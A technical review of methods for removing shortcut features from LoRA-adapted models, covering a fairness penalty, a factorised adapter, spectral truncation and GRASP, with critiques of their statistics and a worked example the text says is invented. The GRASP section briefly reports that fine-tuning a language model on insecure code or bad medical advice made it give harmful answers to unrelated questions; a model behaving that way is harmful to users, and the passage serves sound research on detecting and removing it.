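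The penalty had its largest effect on recognizing bald people in CelebA. With ordinary LoRA, the share of bald people the model recognized differed between men and women by 43 ± 18 points. With the penalty, the difference fell to 1.7 points, and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.6%. On the other three tasks, the difference between men and women changed by at most 1.6 points.

The result for baldness is fragile because the test set probably contained very few bald women. Judging from the reported differences and ratios, the penalized model appears to have recognized all of them, while another method recognized almost exactly half in every run. The penalty as printed also contradicts its stated aim. It measures how far the overlap between the adapters is from an identity matrix, so it is smallest when the adapters line up. This may be only a misprint, but the formula is worth checking before implementing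 the method.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns to make gender hard to predict, but it lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. They found no clear benefit from subtracting the gender adapter from the pretrained weights.

If the shortcut is the background, the separate labels could come from scenery photographs with little effort. However, the method assumes that the two sets contain similar images, and photographs of empty lakes may be too different from photographs of lakes with birds on them.

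### The factorised adapter

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* proposes FVAE-LoRA, which replaces LoRA's matrix A with a small network that tries to separate task information from everything else. In each adapted layer, training works as follows:

1. Two encoders process the layer's input x. Each produces the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, from which the method draws a vector of 16 numbers. Call the vectors z₁ (the task part) and z₂ (the residual part).
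2. A decoder tries to reconstruct x from z₁ and z₂ together.
3. Only z₁ affects the prediction. The layer's output is W₀x + Bz₁.
4. The training loss combines the classification error with the reconstruction error and two further terms. One keeps z₁ close to a standard Gaussian centred on 0. The other pushes z₂ towards a Gaussian centred on 1.5, so that the two parts occupy different regions.

After training, the method discards the decoder and the second encoder. The adapter can't be merged into W₀, because the remaining encoder is nonlinear. Training takes about 30% longer than with DoRA, a common LoRA variant.

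The method needs no group labels for its training loss, and the paper tested it on ViT-B/16 against ordinary LoRA at the same rank:

| Dataset | Worst group, LoRA | Worst group, factorised adapter | Gain | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 54.8 ± 8.1% | 62.0 ± 4.8% | 7.2 points | +1.4 points |
| CelebA | 40.0 ± 3.5% | 43.3 ± 6.7% | 3.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Waterbirds | 75.5 ± 0.9% | 75.9 ± 3.7% | 0.4 points | +0.6 points |

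If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the standard errors of the gains are 5.4, 4.4 and 2.2 points, and each gain is less than 1.4 standard errors. The gain on CelebA amounts to classifying six more of the 180 blond men correctly. The results are compatible with a useful improvement on Animals, but also with no improvement on any dataset.

The comparison may also favour the new adapter, because several of its coefficients were tuned for robustness. If that tuning used worst-group accuracy, the method needed group labels after all.

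A more basic objection is that the classification loss rewards any information in z₁ that predicts the training labels, and water predicts them 95% of the time. Nothing in the loss assigns water to the residual part. According to the paper, biases in the training data could become concentrated in the task part. One could check for this by training a probe to predict the background from z₁. If the probe succeeds easily and the model's predictions still change when the background changes, the separation has failed.

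### Spectral truncation

A much cheaper idea is to edit the weights after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, do this in four steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update ΔW for each matrix.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition.
3. Keep the largest singular values, for example the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
4. Add the truncated update back to the pretrained weights and test the model.

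They tested three language models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters on four text classification tasks, after full fine-tuning. One task was to detect toxic comments, where mentions of identity groups were the shortcut. For each model and task, they chose the truncation that most reduced the difference in accuracy between the majority and minority groups while costing less than 2 points of average accuracy. The difference shrank in all 12 cases, by 23% to 68%. (The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times for toxic comments, but 68% is only about three times.)

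The edit requires no training data, but Sun and Troitskii chose how much to keep by picking the setting that performed best on group-balanced evaluation data. A user without group labels couldn't make the same choice. Picking the best of many settings also makes the reported gains somewhat optimistic.

Two of their controls suggest that the order of the singular values matters. Keeping the smallest singular values made accuracy collapse faster than the group difference shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. In a third control, they trained LoRA models on the toxic comments at ranks from 16 to 256. At every rank, the group difference was about the same as in the fully fine-tuned model. Truncating an update to low rank therefore has a different effect from training a low-rank update.

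Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning has enough directions to encode the shortcut in weak ones, which truncation then removes, while LoRA has fewer directions and has to fit the task and the shortcut into the same ones. If so, truncation may work less well on a LoRA adapter. But the control tested only the choice of training rank, and a direct test would truncate a trained LoRA update. At rank 16, keeping 5% to 20% of the directions would leave one to four per matrix.

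Truncating most of a ViT's LoRA update moves its features back towards the pretrained ones, but a new head will have been trained on the adapted features. Any test on a ViT should therefore refit the head after truncation, and also refit it without truncation to show which step helped.

In one experiment, truncation failed to remove the shortcut selectively. The training data had a marker added to every negative film review and to no positive ones, so the model could learn the marker alone. Truncation removed the model's reliance on the marker only by undoing the fine-tuning, which raised accuracy from about 51% to the original model's 87%. A warning sign of this failure is that the difference between groups shrinks only as the model's predictions return to those it made before fine-tuning.

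### Gradient-based identification

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* looks for the shortcut at the other end of the spectrum. Its method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary LoRA adapter on the biased data.
2. For each adapted matrix, take the strongest singular direction of the update, with output vector u and input vector v. Treat it as the shortcut, and discard the adapter.
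3. Train a new adapter from the start. At every step, remove the part of each weight gradient G that lies along this direction: G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The method leaves the pretrained weights along uvᵀ in place, so the model keeps what it learned about the shortcut feature in pretraining. The method is meant only to prevent new reliance on that feature. It requires no group labels, but training takes about twice as long.

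Besides splitting each example's gradient into a shortcut part and a task part, the theory assumes that the shortcut part points in the same direction for every example, while the task part is spread over many directions. The shortcut's average gradient must also be much stronger than the task's. Let a be the average strength of the shortcut gradient, m the size of the average task gradient, and q the number of directions the task covers. The match between the identified direction and the true shortcut, which is 1 when they coincide, is then at least

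1 − 2m/(a√q) − a noise term that shrinks with more data

If the task gradient is a tenth as strong as the shortcut and covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96 before noise. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the lower bound on the match is zero, which is uninformative.

The paper tested GRASP on generative language models and includes no vision experiments. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP reduced the harmful answers from 4.0% of coherent answers to none, while the score on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

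Bird classification fits the assumptions poorly. The 240 training images in Waterbirds whose background conflicts with the label train the model against the shortcut. A two-class task may also cover very few directions, particularly in the last layer. The strongest direction could then encode both the background and the bird, and removing it would damage both. A fall in accuracy on every group, including waterbirds on water, would be a sign of this.

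GRASP and spectral truncation rest on opposite assumptions, since truncation keeps the strongest directions and GRASP blocks the strongest one. Both assumptions could hold for the data each method was used on. The harmful tone was present in every example of insecure code, which would make its gradient unusually consistent, while the shortcuts in the text classification tasks were less regular. A user with some group labels can test which assumption fits a new dataset by removing the strongest direction from a finished update, separately removing the weakest ones, and comparing the accuracy on each group.

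### A worked decision

The results in this example are invented. A user has adapted a ViT-B/16 with LoRA to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and suspects that the model relies on the background. The training set resembles Waterbirds but has no background labels. The user also has 200 held-out photographs with group labels, 50 from each group.

The first step is to measure the problem. The user tests the LoRA model on all 200 photographs, then fits a balanced head on its features with five-fold cross-validation, so that each photograph is tested by a head that wasn't trained on it. Each head has 768 features but only 160 training photographs, so it could fit almost any labels perfectly. The penalty γ is therefore essential, and the user chooses it using only the photographs in each training fold.

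| Group | LoRA model | With a balanced head |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 47/50 (94%) | 44/50 (88%) |
| Landbird on water | 35/50 (70%) | 41/50 (82%) |
| Waterbird on land | 29/50 (58%) | 40/50 (80%) |
| Waterbird on water | 46/50 (92%) | 43/50 (86%) |

The LoRA model's accuracy on waterbirds falls 34 points when the background changes. The standard error is about 8 points, so the drop is strong evidence of a problem even with this small a sample. The balanced head raises worst-group accuracy from 58% to 80%, so the adapted features must still encode much of what distinguishes the birds.

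**Whether the new head is worth using depends on how often backgrounds match and which errors matter most.** The new head is 6 points worse on matching backgrounds and 17 points better on conflicting ones. With equal numbers of each class, it improves average accuracy only if fewer than about 74% (17/23) of the photographs in use have matching backgrounds. If 95% match, as in training, average accuracy falls from about 91.6% to 86.7%. The user might still accept this if errors on unusual backgrounds are especially serious.

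If the balanced head had not helped, the user would fit the same head on the original pretrained features. A good result would suggest that the adapter was the problem, and it would then be reasonable to reduce the adapter's scale or repeat the rank sweep. A poor result would be a reason to retrain the adapter with reweighted groups.

Reweighting requires background labels for the training set, but the user doesn't have to label all 4,795 photographs by hand, because a probe trained on the 200 photographs can predict the background of the rest. If the probe were right 95% of the time, it would correctly group 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But it would also put about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water in the same group, so half of the photographs in that group would be misplaced. The user could fix most of these mistakes by checking only the photographs in the two predicted rare groups,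 about 456 in total.

The label-free methods come last in this case. The factorised adapter shows no clear gain on Waterbirds, and GRASP's assumptions are doubtful for two classes. Truncating the adapter is quick enough to try, as long as the user refits the head and compares the result with the balanced head alone.

The final score needs new photographs because the 200 were already used to make several choices. With about 180 new photographs of waterbirds on land, an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.
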